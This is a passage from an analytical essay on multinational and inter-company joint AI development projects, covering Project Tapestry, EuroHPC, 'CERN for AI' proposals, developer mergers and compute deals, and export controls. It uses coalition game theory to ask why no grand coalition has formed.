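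Tapestry's designers also tried to limit the power of any one partner. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic calls this principle "anti-capture", meaning that no partner should lose access to what it helped build because another changes its strategy. A partner that leaves would keep the latest base model and lose only later updates. This raises the value a breakaway group can produce on its own without raising the value of the whole project, so fewer ways of dividing that value are stable. But it makes joining safer for partners in different jurisdictions, who may be unable to enforce an agreement.

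Europe pools money and chips on a larger scale. The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through an organisation called EuroHPC. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU's share of the computing time on each machine is proportional to its share of the cost. If money is the only input and value per euro never falls as the pool grows, this proportional division is in the core. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these machines, Jupiter in Germany, already has 24,000 GPUs, and that five planned "gigafactories" are to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

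So far these machines mostly serve separate users. EuroHPC's AI Factories give start-ups and academics access to supercomputers. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) consider them valuable but too small and scattered for frontier development. If every user trains its own model, the pool is worth roughly as much as the separate projects added together. The members save money by buying and running the machines together, but they don't gain from sharing a better model. The gigafactories could provide half a million chips for a joint model, but only if their owners agreed to use them that way.

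### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Proposals for such a model often take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries share accelerators that none would build alone. According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, later catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. People applied it to a public counterweight to commercial developers, an institute that tests models, plans to make Europe more competitive in computing, and plans to build frontier models jointly.

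Joint training and a joint testing institute would be very different games. Joint training has a large fixed cost, and its members can keep the model to themselves. A testing institute costs much less, and countries that did not pay for it could still read its findings, so its main problem would be free riding.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has produced the most detailed European design for joint training. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated in 2024 that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites with fast links between them. Each superchip does about as much arithmetic as five H100s, so the total equals roughly a million H100s. At 40% of its maximum speed, such a system could have trained Apertus in about five hours.

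Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money. The first members would be countries in the European Economic Area and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A tiered structure would let others join later without access to sensitive technology. Member countries would keep ultimate control. Reddel and Pataki suggest that members hold shares and receive dividends from commercial models.

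Frontier costs have since outgrown this budget. About €11 billion a year is roughly an eighth of the eventual yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest computing contracts. With an eighth of the leader's compute, the same algorithms and κ = 0.454, a project would reach 39% of the leader's time horizon. At the current pace of progress, it would be about five months behind, no closer to the leader than the best open-weight models are. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the project, because Anthropic will use much of its compute to serve customers. Still, members might pay a great deal for a model not much better than one they could download, so at this scale the case for the project depends mainly on the control it gives them.

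Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint AI project for "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. Foreign companies can cut off access to closed models. Open models come with licence restrictions, and developers may stop releasing them if governments decide they are too dangerous. A national developer would protect a country's independence but duplicate its neighbours' spending. In a joint project, countries would share the fixed cost of training, and each would pay to run the model for its own users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

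Abecassis and colleagues warn that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, with the leaders' advantages growing, but they also cite DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral as evidence that a project can get near the frontier without matching the leaders' spending. If that is true, a single rich country could do the same, and pooling would save less. Their figures on talent are also too encouraging. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who emigrated and now work for American companies.

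Other versions would include the current leaders. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a small coalition of companies and countries that gradually admits more members. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then pool their work on capabilities. Brundage thinks pooling capabilities first would make theft more likely. But this order postpones most of the gains, so early members would pay for years before they shared a better model. Brundage also suggests testing whether the project can divide its algorithmic secrets among separate teams, so that anyone who leaves knows only a part. This would make a breakaway project less valuable and the coalition easier to hold together, but it would slow the exchange of ideas, which is one of the reasons to merge.

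A 2024 Future of Life Institute proposal combined joint training with enforcement. One international facility would carry out frontier training runs, and countries could import large numbers of chips only if they accepted inspection. In terms of the core, import restrictions hold a coalition together by reducing what anyone can achieve outside it. The countries that control the chip supply would therefore have to agree before the project starts.

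Some advocates of AI safety consider joint AI projects a distraction. They argue that the politically realistic version, a new European laboratory, would remain generations behind and do little to reduce risk, and that a version that would help, in which all the leading companies pause and merge, is unrealistic. They would prefer a treaty banning the most dangerous developments and an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This objection assumes that political will and enforcement are scarcer than research. Frazier, a legal scholar, argues instead that an international research body would have the best chance of detecting AI's risks. A government that mainly wants independence from foreign suppliers also has little reason to accept the objection, because an inspection agency would not give it a model.

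The comparison with CERN also has limits. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists reasons for CERN's success, including a treaty that guarantees long-term funding and independence from industry and any one country. Both would help an AI project keep its agreements. But particle physics has little direct commercial value, so CERN's members rarely have to decide who may sell its discoveries.

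### One project or several

A stable joint project would not necessarily be good for the world. The core depends only on what the members can gain, and the project may harm outsiders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers these wider effects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The essay tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse than several, but describes the question as very uncertain.

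A single joint project would end most racing between Western developers. It might also increase their lead over China, since pooled compute should speed up development. A larger lead would leave more time to pause when safety required it. Brundage makes a similar argument for a project far ahead of all others. But China could respond by merging its own projects, and then the lead might not grow. Forethought adds that competition can improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and customers may prefer safer products.

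A single project could also make security better or worse. It has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it is a more attractive target. Forethought notes that a very large project might have more weak points than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. One reply is that the comparison should hold total resources constant, since three companies with the same total staff and chips as one project still have three sets of software to secure.

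Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Without rival developers, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely. A government could reduce this problem, while keeping much of the saving from training only once, by letting many companies adapt the joint model and compete for customers. But a government can reverse such a policy more easily than it can recreate lost competitors. Critics of the essay, however, doubt that one responsible developer among several would be enough to protect everyone from the rest.

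In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought examines whether a project run by several governments is desirable and what the best feasible version would be. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, also published in 2026, includes a draft treaty. With more governments in charge, no single government could easily seize control, but the members would have more to disagree about. As in the calculation for three blocs, even modest costs of cooperation could make it better to leave a member out.

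### Mergers, splits and compute deals

In late 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the strongest public models. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers are the main challengers. Many more developers compete in the market for less capable models.

No two of the three leaders have merged. In 2023 Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to pool their researchers and computing power. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, which gave it data and users, and SpaceX bought the combined company in 2026. In each case the merging organisations already had the same owner or controlling shareholder, who could decide how to divide the gains. These mergers suggest that pooling creates value, but they are not evidence that independent rivals could agree on how to divide it.

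Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had approached its rival Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Anthropic declined. Its founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly because they disagreed with the company's direction. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two other senior figures at OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, respectively. Money cannot easily settle disagreements about how to develop AI, so a division of the gains that is in the core in theory may still fail to keep such people in one company. Researchers also take much of what they know with them, which makes leaving more attractive.

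Developers have been much more willing to combine with companies that own chips. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also uses Google's chips. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI bought and installed AMD chips. OpenAI also formed a joint venture, Stargate, with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres.

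This pattern fits the earlier example, in which A and B own compute and D has the talent. D gains most from the first partner and can make A and B compete. Anthropic has done this with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI has steadily loosened its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. The example does not match the industry exactly, because chips are scarce enough for a developer to want several suppliers at once. The industry also has several developers, so cloud companies can invest in more than one, and Microsoft now has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

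Shares in a company solve part of the problem of how to divide the gains from a joint project. The partners do not have to agree in advance on what a model will be worth, because the value of each stake depends on the result. Countries have no equally simple way to divide security or influence.

### Blocs between states

States have put more effort into restricting each other's AI inputs than into pooling their own. The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A rule issued in January 2025 would have sorted countries into three groups, with 18 allies free to buy chips and most other countries subject to limits. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The deal exchanges money for compute,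 as in the theory, but it is a chip sale between rivals that continued to train separate models.

Export controls reduce what other blocs can achieve without the United States. The effect on the quality of their models may be limited, because a bloc that loses half its chips loses much less than half its worth. Restricting access to finished models could matter more. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure.

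The same month, the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen would anchor India's role in Project Tapestry. The order was probably not the only reason, since the first planning workshop had already taken place in May. But in theory such an order should encourage projects that exclude the United States. If countries can buy access to American models, they already have much of what a joint project would give them. Once they doubt that access will last, they gain more by building a model together. The restriction also reduces what they can get on their own if the joint effort fails.

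China has proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list from October that covers 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so existing open models would remain available to followers. However, the draft could make it harder for Chinese developers to share unpublished methods with foreign partners.

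The larger international groupings do not yet resemble joint AI projects. The US-led Pax Silica began as an agreement on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy, and China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation as a forum for cooperation and common rules. Members can benefit from either without training a model together. Countries can also work with more than one group, whereas the usual theory places each party in exactly one coalition. India, for example, has its own national models, takes part in Tapestry, and appears in proposals for partnerships with France, Japan and the other middle powers.

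### Why there is no grand coalition

The simplest explanation for the lack of a grand coalition would be that its core is empty. But a project with a non-empty core, or even a convex one, could also fail to form for legal or political reasons. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Main obstacle | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition law | Developers ask for exemptions and pool their research once they have them |
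| Secrecy | Developers share chips and data centres but keep their algorithms apart |
| Security | Projects form among partners with similar safeguards and resist adding more sites |
| Mistrust | Projects form once partners can verify contributions or enforce agreements |
| Small gains | Partners show little interest even when an agreement would be legal and enforceable |
| An empty core | Partners reach agreements, but outsiders keep luring members away with better offers |

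Competition law probably discourages some joint projects between companies. The AI Alliance publishes competition guidelines for its members, and a merger of two leading developers would face a long investigation. But the law permits some smaller forms of cooperation. Since 1984, American law has treated joint research ventures more leniently than other agreements between competitors. Britain's competition authority reviewed the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and blocked neither. If the law were the only obstacle, the leading developers would have a strong reason to share at least some of their research on capabilities. Competition law also does not explain why governments, which do not need a competition authority's permission, have no joint frontier project.

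Secrecy fits companies' behaviour better. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Microsoft and Amazon, but they guard their methods from each other, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. One test would be whether rivals pool a type of research once its methods are widely known. If they still keep it separate, they may be more worried about strengthening a competitor than about losing secrets.

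For states, security and mistrust are hard to separate, because a government that doubts its partners will also demand stricter safeguards. If two governments accepted inspections of each other's data centres without sharing secrets, but still refused to train a model together, the obstacle would more likely be security or a dispute over shares than mistrust. Mistrust should also matter less in Tapestry, a smaller project whose partners keep their data and can leave with the model. If well-equipped organisations still don't join, they probably expect to gain too little.

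AI developers have shown little sign yet of the repeated regrouping that an empty core would produce. The reported talks between OpenAI and Anthropic ended in a refusal, and nobody has described a series of rival offers over how to divide a joint company. Cloud companies compete for developers, but a developer that accepts a new supplier usually keeps the old one. The lack of regrouping is only weak evidence against an empty core, because parties that expected a joint project to fail might never start one.

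A more direct approach is to measure what different coalitions can achieve. Tapestry's next stage, from September to November 2026, was designed to extend training from two sites to many. Four sites can form 15 coalitions, counting each site alone and all four together. The partners could train a small model for every coalition, with each site using only its own data and chips, and estimate what each model was worth to the members. They could then calculate the core and the Shapley value, and check the 24 inequalities that a convex game of four parties must satisfy. The results would not necessarily apply to a frontier model, whose cost and strategic value are much greater, but repeating this at two or three sizes would show whether the later partners' contributions grow or shrink with scale.
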